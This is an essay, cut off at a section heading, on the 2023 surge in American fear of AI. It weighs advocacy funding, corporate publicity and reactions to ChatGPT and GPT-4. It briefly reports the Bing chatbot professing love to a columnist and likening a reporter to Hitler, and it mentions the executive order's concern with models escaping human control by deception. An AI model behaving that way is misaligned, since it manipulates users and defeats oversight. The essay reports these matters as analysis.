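# The 2023 surge in American fear of AI: public-relations campaign or response to real change

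## What happened in 2023 and the competing explanations

In the first half of 2023, the idea that artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity became a mainstream subject in the United States. Researchers and a few donors had argued about it for more than a decade, mostly on specialist websites and in academic books. Within about six months of the release of the chatbot ChatGPT, a reporter had raised it at the White House, a senator had asked the head of an AI company about it at a hearing, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies had signed a public warning.

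People still disagree about why Americans' fear of AI surged in 2023. Some commentators say rich donors or AI companies manufactured the alarm, and they point out that experts' estimates of the danger had hardly changed. Others think Americans were reacting to a real jump in what computers could do. Both explanations could be partly right, since advocates can campaign about a real change.

### From ChatGPT to the Senate forums

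OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Early coverage rarely mentioned human extinction. Journalists at first wrote about copyright in AI-made images and students using the chatbot to cheat, according to Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile history of the year by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt.

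The tone changed in February, after Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine, Bing. On 16 February the New York Times columnist Roose (2023) described in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* how the bot had declared its love for him. Weiss-Blatt treats this column as the turning point, and quotes Microsoft's chief technology officer calling it "one of the most-read stories in New York Times history". WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* reports that the bot compared Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. Testers at NPR also had strange exchanges with it. Microsoft had given journalists early access to the chatbot, so no advocacy group had to arrange these encounters.

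OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, on 14 March. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, followed with the pause letter, an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute dated the letter 22 March but made it public about a week later. Fortune (2023) reported that it had more than 1,100 signatories by 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), warns of propaganda and lost jobs before it mentions the "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace us. It applies an older argument to a new model, and its footnotes cite books on dangerous AI from the previous decade alongside OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper on early experiments with the model.

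That same week Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the subject, argued in Time that six months was far too short and called for a moratorium that was "indefinite and worldwide", as quoted in Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. On 30 March the Fox reporter Peter Doocy read Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" to White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and asked whether she agreed that it did not sound good. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter several times. Jean-Pierre replied that "a comprehensive process" was in place, thanked Doocy for the drama and took the next question.

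Geoffrey Hinton was harder to ridicule, because he had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind current AI. On 1 May he announced his departure from Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes him as writing that he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and reports his praise for the company's conduct. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) quotes him as saying, "Obviously, I no longer think that."

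On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator Josh Hawley said that nobody could have held such a hearing a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness" (rush transcript, Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Altman told the senators that government intervention would be critical (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*), and he suggested licences for the most capable models.

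An exchange in the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, gives a good idea of what senators feared that spring. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read Altman one of his old remarks, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare". Altman talked about jobs in his reply. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear. When pressed, Altman said that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

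The companies' leaders were more explicit two weeks later, when they signed a one-sentence statement published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hinton and more than 350 others in the field, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for people who had voiced such concerns only in private. Time put "The End of Humanity" on its 12 June cover.

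By autumn the subject had become a matter of formal policy. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened nine private "AI Insight Forums". More than 60 senators attended the opening session on 13 September (Akin Gump, *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum*, 2023) and sat for hours with Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates (Jalonick and O'Brien, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, 2023). On 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It opens with a list of harms: fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, displaced workers, stifled competition and risks to national security. The list does not include extinction, but the order's definition of a high-risk model covers systems that could escape human control by deception, the mechanism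 that Yudkowsky and others had worried about for years.

The eighth forum, on 6 December, dealt with "doomsday scenarios", which had been a joke at the White House eight months earlier. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) recalled the pause letter, then said, "The goal is not to cause panic." According to Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, Schumer then gave each of the seventeen participants thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.

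### Advocacy, hidden sponsorship and marketing

Much of the dispute over 2023 comes from loosely used words. Here, hype means hopeful or fearful claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence. The definition includes fearful claims because critics at the time linked the two kinds. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* attributed the predictions of doom and the grand promises to the same people, including Musk. Extinction risk is the probability that AI causes human extinction. Survey questions about it often also include "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", meaning that people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

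Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good per dollar, also comes up constantly. Many of its donors fund work on extinction risk from AI, and the suspicion that someone paid to create the alarm comes from that funding.

A coordinated campaign is an effort by several actors, working to a shared plan, to change what the public believes, and it can be entirely open. Astroturfing is a campaign that its organisers disguise as spontaneous public feeling by hiding who pays for it. Critics of the 2023 alarm sometimes conflate these two charges with each other and with a complaint about corporate publicity, although each needs its own proof.

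Open advocacy is the easiest to document, because advocates publish it. On 31 March, Akhil (2023) asked readers of the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* to share the pause letter with friends, family and colleagues, and listed the Financial Times, Wired and The New York Times among the outlets that had covered it. Around the same time, users of an AI-safety forum opened a thread, *Widening Overton Window*, on how "best to capitalize on this sudden attention". One commenter urged organisations to use any political or public-relations resources they had before the public lost interest. These people plainly wanted to influence opinion. They also wrote as if the attention had surprised them, which would be odd if they had planned to create it, though a forum thread gives little evidence of what the funded organisations were doing.

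Covert sponsorship leaves different traces, such as undisclosed payments, scripts given to supposedly independent speakers, and front groups. A grant listed on the donor's public website is not covert in this sense. The case is less clear when a donor discloses a grant but a newspaper quotes the grantee without mentioning it. That omission is a fair criticism of the reporting, but it is not astroturfing.

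A company that markets itself pays for its own message and expects to earn the cost back through customers, investors, recruits or favourable rules, whereas a donor to a nonprofit usually expects no return. Altman's Senate testimony may have been both sincere and good for OpenAI. Proof that it helped the company would not show that donors had paid for the pause letter, nor could anyone learn OpenAI's sales strategy from a complete list of grants to the Center for AI Safety.

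### Four quantities that the debate runs together

When people say that "AI fear rose in 2023", they may mean any of four things. News attention is how much the press publishes on the subject and how many people read it, which the readership of Roose's Bing column helps measure. Public fear is what people tell pollsters. Expert estimates are the probabilities of an AI catastrophe that researchers and forecasters give when asked. The risk itself is how likely such a catastrophe actually is, which nobody can measure directly.

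The four can move separately. Public fear could have risen in response to real information even if experts' estimates stayed flat through 2023, because most Americans had never heard those estimates before. Someone who learned in May that Hinton was worried acquired real information, even if the average opinion among his colleagues was the same as the year before. Flat estimates therefore wouldn't prove that publicity had manipulated the public, but they would count against the explanation that experts as a group saw the new models, revised their views sharply and alarmed everyone else.

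The opposite mistake is to treat fear as evidence of danger. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, and presents the experts' statement as affirming that sentiment. The poll shows how common this belief was among Americans but is not evidence of whether they were right.

Schumer's round of p(doom) figures showed several problems with expert estimates. The answers Miller collected ranged from zero to double digits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the zeros coincided "almost perfectly" with the people who had a financial interest, though Russell was hardly neutral himself, having signed the pause letter. Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst, gave no number and placed the risk near that of other unproven dangers, such as a particle accelerator making a black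 hole. Russell objected to the question itself, calling doom "a decision problem" rather than something to forecast like the weather, because the outcome depends on what people choose to do. If he is right, a warning that people heed lowers the risk it describes, so a later fall in the estimates would not show that the warning had been hype.

"Public fear" of AI can also refer to different worries. The fear Blumenthal expressed at the May hearing, for example, was about unemployment. A rise in worry about AI in general is therefore weak evidence of a rise in worry about extinction.

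### Three explanations and what each predicts

The rival accounts are easiest to tell apart by asking what would have happened in a slightly different 2023.

According to the campaign explanation, organised actors produced the alarm, and without their money and planning most of the fear would not have arisen, even with the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. According to the amplification explanation, the fear was mainly a reaction to the products themselves, but organised advocates made it larger and steered it towards extinction. Without them there would still have been a surge, but a smaller one, probably more about jobs and cheating. According to the spontaneous explanation, the year would have gone much the same without the advocates.

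Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt essay is a clear example of the donor version of the campaign explanation. It describes an "influence campaign" backed by tech billionaires and traces the money to effective altruist funders. The company version blames the AI firms. Anonymous commenters were already proposing it on the day of the extinction statement, under Slashdot's *AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. They argued that a product that might end the world must be worth investing in, and that complicated rules would keep out smaller rivals. That last outcome is called regulatory capture, where rules are shaped to protect the firms they are meant to restrain. The comments are evidence only that the suspicion arose at once. Participants in Schumer's December forum raised the same theory and the group quickly rejected it, but the group included staff from OpenAI and Anthropic.

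Critics often make both charges together, but different evidence would support each. If donors were behind the alarm, we would expect nonprofits to have led it and the companies to have joined late or resisted. If the companies were behind it, their executives would probably have led it and asked for rules they could accept. The pause letter called for the labs to stop their most valuable work, and Roose noted that few people at the leading labs signed it. The chief executives of those labs did sign the extinction statement, which did not call for them to stop any work.

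Hawley's remark about public consciousness supports the spontaneous explanation, as does the Associated Press report on the extinction statement, in which O'Brien tied the growing worry to a new generation of highly capable chatbots. A sceptic can accept this explanation too. Omaar argues in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* that technological breakthroughs often bring claims that humanity has acquired a power beyond its control, which would make the fear both unplanned and exaggerated.

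The table sets out what each explanation leads one to expect.

| | Campaign | Amplification | Spontaneous reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Alarm follows spending and planned publicity, even when no new product has appeared | Products and incidents come first; advocates respond within days or weeks and push attention higher | Alarm follows products and incidents, and the letters add little |
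| Money | Large sums for publicity before the surge, traceable to the coverage | Years of funding for research and small organisations; publicity budgets grow once attention arrives | Little money anywhere near the coverage |
| Uniformity of message | The same phrases and demands from supposedly separate speakers | A shared core, with open disagreement about remedies | Many unrelated fears, with extinction as one among them |
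| Who joins in | Mostly grantees, employees and allies | Old advocates plus newcomers with no financial tie, some at a cost to themselves | Mostly people with no link to the advocates |
| Whether attention lasts | Fades when the spending stops or the sponsors get what they want | Jumps with each new event; advocates keep it alive in between | Rises and falls with the technology |

Bing's outbursts and the release of GPT-4 both came before the pause letter. That order counts against the simplest version of the campaign explanation, but competent campaigners would also wait for a newsworthy event. Grants made years before 2023 are about equally likely under the campaign and amplification explanations, so they do little to distinguish the two. Knowing what publicity money bought, and when, would help more.

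Uniform wording can also mislead. Hendrycks told Roose that the center kept its statement to 22 words so that people who disagreed about specific risks and remedies could all sign it. The several hundred signatories therefore used identical language by design, and what they said in their own words before and afterwards is more useful evidence.

Whether public attention to the dangers of AI would last was the one test that nobody could run in 2023. Even now the result needs careful interpretation, because a rich enough sponsor can keep a subject in the news for years. The strongest evidence against the campaign explanation would be attention that kept returning after new technical events, among people whom no sponsor was paying.

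## What AI-safety groups and their donors did

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who urged readers of her Techdirt essay to "follow the money", made the most detailed case that donors produced the alarm. She counted half a billion dollars in publicly disclosed grants from effective-altruist funders since 2014, all for work on the existential dangers of advanced AI. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a grant-maker that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, mainly fund. Other funds gave smaller amounts, including one that belonged to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT.

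Weiss-Blatt links the grants to the press coverage. Both open letters of 2023, the pause letter and the extinction statement, came from groups inside this network. People from these and similar groups wrote many opinion pieces warning about AI, and some were soon advising legislators. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, took part in Schumer's forums. Connor Leahy, of the AI company Conjecture, proposed a global "kill switch" for AI at Britain's House of Lords. By October 2023, two months before the essay appeared, Weiss-Blatt had accused smaller groups of testing which phrases would persuade which voters. In her view, a few billionaires funded an extreme idea, and their grantees spread it through the press and into politics.

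She points out that the grants did not pay for work on jobs, privacy, fairness or disinformation. This gap may matter more than the total. Donors had paid people for years to think about catastrophe, so a reporter looking for an expert on the dangers of AI in March 2023 could easily find one with an institute, a fully developed argument and time to talk. This could tilt coverage towards extinction without anyone planning it, as the amplification explanation predicts.

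The total is nearly useless as a measure of publicity spending, though, because it combines research, policy work and everything else. Weiss-Blatt raised it to $1.6 billion a year later, in Techdirt's *2024*. About two-fifths of that is a single gift to the Future of Life Institute. Roughly $780 million more is Open Philanthropy's spending on AI and on "global catastrophic risks", a category that also includes its work on pandemics.

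### Whose money it was

In 2023 Weiss-Blatt wrote that Elon Musk had supplied nearly 90 percent of the Future of Life Institute's funds, but that figure was out of date. The institute's *Finances* page credits Musk with seed money for a research grant programme soon after the institute opened in 2014, then describes a "major unconditional contribution" in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Weiss-Blatt soon corrected the point. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) names Musk as the main funder only until 2021 and puts Buterin's gift, made in the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, at $665.8 million.

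According to her later Techdirt essay, the institute grew from a $2.4 million organisation into a $674 million one. On those figures, Buterin's gift made up almost 99 percent of its money. The institute has hardly needed other donors since. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* reports that the institute took in $624,714 in 2023, $600,000 of it from one person, and covered its deficit from Buterin's donation.

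So the institute did not depend on Musk when it published a letter he had signed. It depended on another very rich man, who had little hold over it because his money had already arrived without conditions. Weiss-Blatt nonetheless counts his gift in the $1.6 billion she attributes to the effective altruism movement. Without it, her total falls to about $935 million.

Her claim about the Center for AI Safety is better supported. In 2023 she wrote that more than 90 percent of its funds came from Open Philanthropy, and the 2024 paper more cautiously describes Open Philanthropy as the center's primary funder in 2022. Another critical article, The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, gives the center a grant of "$5.2 billion", evidently an error for $5.2 million. The billion figure is ten times Weiss-Blatt's original figure for the whole field. Open Philanthropy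 listed its 2022 grant to the center as general support, which the recipient can spend as it chooses. The grant is good evidence that the center relied on one donor, but not that the donor ordered the extinction statement.

The corrected accounts also weaken the idea of a single funder, because the two letters came from groups with different main donors. The groups did belong to the same small community. Jaan Tallinn, for instance, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and is the biggest donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the smaller funds in Weiss-Blatt's total.

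### How the letters came out

Both letters took planning. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), an interview study of early signatories, reports that the Future of Life Institute drafted the pause letter and then personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in the industry. It began doing so weeks before the release and collected their signatures before publication, so reporters received a letter that famous people had already signed. The published text cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which was only about two weeks old at the time, so the final wording must have circulated quickly. Signatures passed 50,000 in under two months.

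On 24 March, a few days before the pause letter became public, the New York Times published an essay by Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari warning that "we have summoned an alien intelligence". Harari signed the pause letter. Harris and Raskin had founded the Center for Humane Technology, which was not obviously part of the extinction-risk world. At the end of 2024, Weiss-Blatt reported in Techdirt that the Future of Life Institute had paid for some of Harris's advocacy on existential risk, but she did not give a date for the payment. If it came before the essay, Harris was less independent of the institute than he appeared, and readers had good reason to want to know about it. If it came afterwards, the institute was supporting someone who already agreed with it.

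Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, the founders of the Center for AI Safety, launched their one-sentence statement through a New York Times story with "Industry Leaders" in the headline, aiming to concentrate as much attention as possible in one moment. The same day, Robert Wiblin, research director at the effective-altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, declared that "AI extinction fears have largely won the public debate". Time published an essay by Hendrycks the next day. Tegmark told Britain's Channel 4 that the threat was "going mainstream", according to Weiss-Blatt and colleagues. These people openly wanted to move public opinion and were delighted when they thought they had.

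Only the pause letter called for a specific remedy, but some people signed both letters, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI.

### What the signatories thought they were signing

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec wrote their study of the pause letter for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, including interviews with 21 signatories; the others filled in a form. They admit to a tiny sample and "unabashed sampling bias". Everyone they interviewed had signed the letter except Yu-Ting Kuo, a retired Microsoft vice president, and the sample overrepresents people connected to MIT, where Tegmark teaches. They also let interviewees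 approve how the paper presented them.

Almost none of these people signed in the hope of a six-month pause. Struckman and Kupiec found that most did not expect the letter's apocalyptic passages to come true. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and told them that "Doomsday is not upon us". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one signatory had not read the whole letter.

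They themselves worried mostly about more immediate problems, including convincing falsehoods, voice-cloning fraud, people growing attached to chatbots, lost jobs, the power of a few companies, and the treatment of badly paid data labelers. Many also objected to the pace of AI development. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, compared AI companies to a civil engineer who tests a new kind of bridge on the public. A few feared extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, said that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

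Most of them wanted the letter to attract attention. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, called it "the only way to attract the attention that we have attracted". The roboticist Alan Winfield had regulators in mind: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter might give companies "some cover" for being cautious.

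These interviews suggest that the signatories were not reciting a donor's script, since they disagreed with the institute, with each other and often with the text. But the interviews also show how a letter can exaggerate agreement. A professor who worried about phishing signed a letter that included the question of whether to develop "nonhuman minds" that might replace us, and a newspaper reader would reasonably have assumed that he feared this. Weiss-Blatt also writes in Techdirt that many signatories did not believe in the existential risk. That fits her account of a skilful publicity operation, but it is hard to reconcile with her claim that an extreme ideology was spreading from a paid core. The 37 replies are not enough to establish what share of the 50,000 signatories agreed with the frightening parts.

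### Keeping the story alive and testing the words

By the end of March, some advocates were amazed by how much coverage they were getting. "AI Safety is hot right now," wrote RedFishBlueFish (2023) in *Keep Making AI Safety News*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The writer credited the pause letter with most of the attention but noted that the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein had written about the subject earlier. The post also lists a television interview with Hinton, Yudkowsky's article in Time and, "most remarkably", the question at the White House briefing.

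RedFishBlueFish worried that the media attention would fade, because such news cycles were common and lasting attention was rare. The user proposed that advocates accept every invitation from every outlet and worry less about choosing words carefully. Ben Pace, another user, objected, "I strongly prefer to speak the truth than to get coverage." Pace thought that journalists would push advocates into saying extreme things they did not believe, and that the subject might become politicised as global warming had. Five of the six comments under the post are part of this argument.

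An anonymous post is weak evidence about well-funded organisations, but its author is clearly reacting to events and trying to prolong the concern they raised. An advocacy group had helped to raise that concern by organising a letter, so the post does not support a purely spontaneous explanation either.

Nik Samoylov, founder of the Campaign for AI Safety, told supporters in a newsletter, *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org*, that his focus that month was testing messages. He wanted to write a handbook on how to communicate existential risk and call for a moratorium. He was running surveys to find out which stories convinced people, had tested some billboards, and was trying out a radio advertisement in Cairns, Australia. The campaign had $2,073.24 in its account, and Samoylov said it spent more than that each week. About 160 people had joined its online chat group, "AGI Moratorium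 HQ".

The newsletter is undated, but a supporter's comment below it mentions having "a few months to get a Pause in place", so it almost certainly followed the pause letter. These tests therefore came too late to explain Roose's Bing column, the letter or the White House question. The case of the Existential Risk Observatory, the other group Weiss-Blatt accuses, is less clear. For some years before the surge it had been trying to reach a wider public, and its interest in persuasive wording may well predate ChatGPT.

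Weiss-Blatt objects to how the two groups tailored their messages. *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, a summary of her articles in the newsletter Ben's Bites, reports that the groups compared responses by age, gender and politics. "Dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans, and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. The groups then sent policy proposals to governments, and their next target was Britain's AI Safety Summit.

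Charities and political parties routinely test their messages, so testing alone doesn't make a message false. The better objection is that these surveys select for whatever wording moves people, which may not be the most accurate. A group that believes everyone may die would be tempted to prefer the more persuasive wording. But the only budget on record for these tests is tiny, and the movement had not agreed to do mass outreach at all. When the supporter who reposted Samoylov's newsletter announced that the debate over mass outreach was "over", another reader called the statement "very hostile" and warned that outreach could significantly harm later efforts.

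### Fellows in Washington

The donors' influence on officials is much better documented. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a summary for Fortune, lists fellows with three senators who led AI legislation under Schumer: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Richard Blumenthal also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a young nonprofit, recruited the fellows, trained them for about ten weeks and paid their salaries. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to do this.

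Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said in the article that the focus on distant catastrophe would produce unsuitable policies, such as licensing requirements that only a few rich companies could meet. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, argued that fellows should not work on matters in which their funder has an interest. Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

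Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation, The New American reported. He said its founders had begun the fellowship while working as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own legal entity. He denied that the funder had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the relationship as "really hands-off". He said that Horizon took no policy positions, that fellows and their hosts decided what to work on, and that the organisation would refuse money from any donor who wanted a particular policy outcome.

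Neither side's description quite fits the public documents. Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence, but the funder's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, posted on its own website, invited applications and named congressional offices and the executive branch as possible hosts. Open Philanthropy also published its grant of $2,869,940 for the 2022 group of fellows. But the advertisement appeared under Open Philanthropy's name and promised training, mentorship and help with finding a host for placements in 2023, so "separate" is a better description of Horizon as it later became than of its beginnings.

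Horizon was also less financially independent than Zwetsloot suggested. He told the Chronicle that Open Philanthropy would be one of several funders, and the magazine named two others. But Good Ventures, another foundation run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon had spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

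It is harder to establish what the fellows did in their positions. The Washington Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It found two fellows whose official profiles mention work on export controls for advanced computer chips, a policy that many effective altruists support. It also found that some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation. This range of opinion supports Horizon's claim that it does not select for ideology, but a funder can shape policy just by increasing the number of congressional staff who take a subject seriously.

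Documents that emerged in April 2026 concern earlier events but involve the same donors and the same law. The Washington Examiner obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act and described them in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Jason Matheny, who served in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, hired Benjamin Buchanan from the Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy gave the think tank $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it each month. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later asked the Trump administration to keep.

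Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's first funding round, which Tallinn led in early 2021. Donors who own part of an AI company have a possible financial motive that other donors lack. Moskovitz seems to have recognised this problem, since in 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper itself cautioned that ties to the think tank did not mean that its donors had dictated anyone's views. None of the documents it described concern Horizon's fellows, and Matheny had left the White House five months before ChatGPT appeared.

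All this is evidence of donors trying to influence officials. It cannot explain why millions of Americans became more worried in the spring of 2023, because the public had never heard of the fellows. Open Philanthropy approved its grant for the 2022 fellowship that January, when hardly anyone outside the field was discussing extinction, and the money paid for expertise inside government. In the forum post *Quick takes*, lukeprog, who works at the funder, defends that strategy and attributes most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to people "toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years", not to "splashy public communications".

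Influence on officials can reach the public indirectly, because hearings make news. Blumenthal chaired the May hearing at which Altman testified, and by October his office had a Horizon fellow. But at the hearing, Blumenthal turned the discussion of Altman's old remark about "the continued existence of humanity" to unemployment. A senator delivering a donor's message would have kept the focus on human survival, although the fellow may not have joined his office by then.

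Funding for AI policy work in Washington also grew after the public became interested. In October, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis 2023) reported that several wealthy AI policy groups had appeared there "in recent months", most of them with links to effective altruism. By then AI had become one of the most discussed subjects in Congress. Donors had prepared for years to talk to officials, and they took the opportunity when ChatGPT made it much larger.

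### What a paid campaign looks like

If donors had paid for the 2023 alarm, investigators might expect to find something like the sponsored videos of 2025 and 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a recent drive by some people in AI safety "to convince the masses" that superintelligent AI could end civilisation. They sponsored social media posts and worked with established online stars, including the author and YouTuber Hank Green. An eight-week fellowship that ended with an event in Berkeley supported experienced creators, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about books. During the fellowship, 60 percent of each creator's output had to be about AI's effects on society.

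This drive is much closer to the campaign explanation than anything on record for the first half of 2023, because the organisers supported people with existing audiences, set a quota and aimed at the general public. But creators could meet the quota with videos about automation at work as well as catastrophe, so the money influenced the subject of the videos more than what creators said about it. The drive also began when AI was already a large political issue. Whether any of this was astroturfing depends on whether viewers knew about the money, and so on how each creator labelled each post.

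Donors were funding online video before that fellowship. Weiss-Blatt's 2024 essay lists $7,533,224 from Open Philanthropy to Kurzgesagt, a popular science channel, and $4,265,355 to Rational Animations, which makes many videos about AI risk. She quotes Rational Animations saying it had discussed with its funder how to give viewers an easy way into an "intellectual rabbit hole". The
 donor and the producer were plainly discussing how to persuade an audience. But the sums cover each channel's grants as a whole, and Kurzgesagt also makes videos on subjects such as black holes and the immune system, so they overstate the amount spent on promoting fear of AI.

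Spending on this scale does not show whether the videos changed anyone's mind. View counts would show how widely they were watched, but not whether they frightened people or people watched because they were already frightened.

### Whether the money bought distrust

In November 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, accused the movement's funders of manufacturing Americans' distrust of AI. His claim is broader than Weiss-Blatt's original one, since she was explaining only why talk of extinction had become respectable.

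The best evidence against Sacks comes from people who wanted to alarm the public and had trouble doing it. That same month, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, published a paper on involving the public in AI policy. They wrote that communication about existential risk had "not produced sustained mobilization". They suggested that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, struggle to picture exponential growth and don't connect stories about extinction to their own lives. Concern rose when the message was about losing work, damaged relationships or mental health, and the group's own message tests supported this.

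These writers had a reason to call the old approach a failure, since they were recommending a new one. Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, agrees that it failed, though she was reporting other people's research. Reletter's directory page for her newsletter, *AI PANIC*, includes the start of her article on a study of which AI harms would move the public to act. In it she describes years of "human extinction" narratives "that failed to resonate with the public". If she is right, the donors' main message cannot have done much to create the public's distrust. It may still have changed what journalists and politicians talked about, and that part of her case is easier to defend.

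Sacks's charge may become more plausible with time. Campaigners who follow the advice of Trippenbach and colleagues will talk about jobs and mental health, the subjects that most easily worry people, and the 2026 creator fellowship already counted automation towards its quota. A rise in distrust after 2025 could therefore be partly due to paid messages, but it would not be evidence about 2023. In that year the best-documented message tester was asking supporters for their opinion of a radio advertisement in Cairns.

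### How much of a coordinated campaign there was

The advocates clearly aimed to change what the public believed, and they planned the text, signatories and launch of each letter. Evidence of a plan shared across the groups is much harder to find. The groups had different main donors and made different demands, and their supporters quarrelled in public about whether to seek publicity at all. They had all believed since long before 2023 that AI might kill everyone, and people who share a belief often say similar things at the same time without coordinating.

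The evidence for hidden sponsorship is weaker still. Open Philanthropy published its grants, and both organisations put their names on their letters. The main unresolved question is the payments to Harris. A contract from before 24 March 2023 that paid for public warnings would show that one apparently independent speaker was sponsored, and several such contracts would make a serious case for astroturfing.

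Donors built a group of organisations that was ready when the chatbots arrived, and that probably helped fears of extinction compete for public attention with worries about cheating and unemployment. The size of that effect depends on how the press and the public responded to the letters.

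## Whether AI companies gained from warning of extinction

Three days after the heads of the leading AI labs signed the extinction statement, The Atlantic published the best-known attack on their motives. In *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, Wong (2023) interviewed critics who thought that AI companies benefited from frightening people. These critics and others say a warning can advertise a product's power, draw attention away from the companies' market power and the harm AI already does, or lead to licensing rules that keep out smaller rivals.

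### Warnings as advertising

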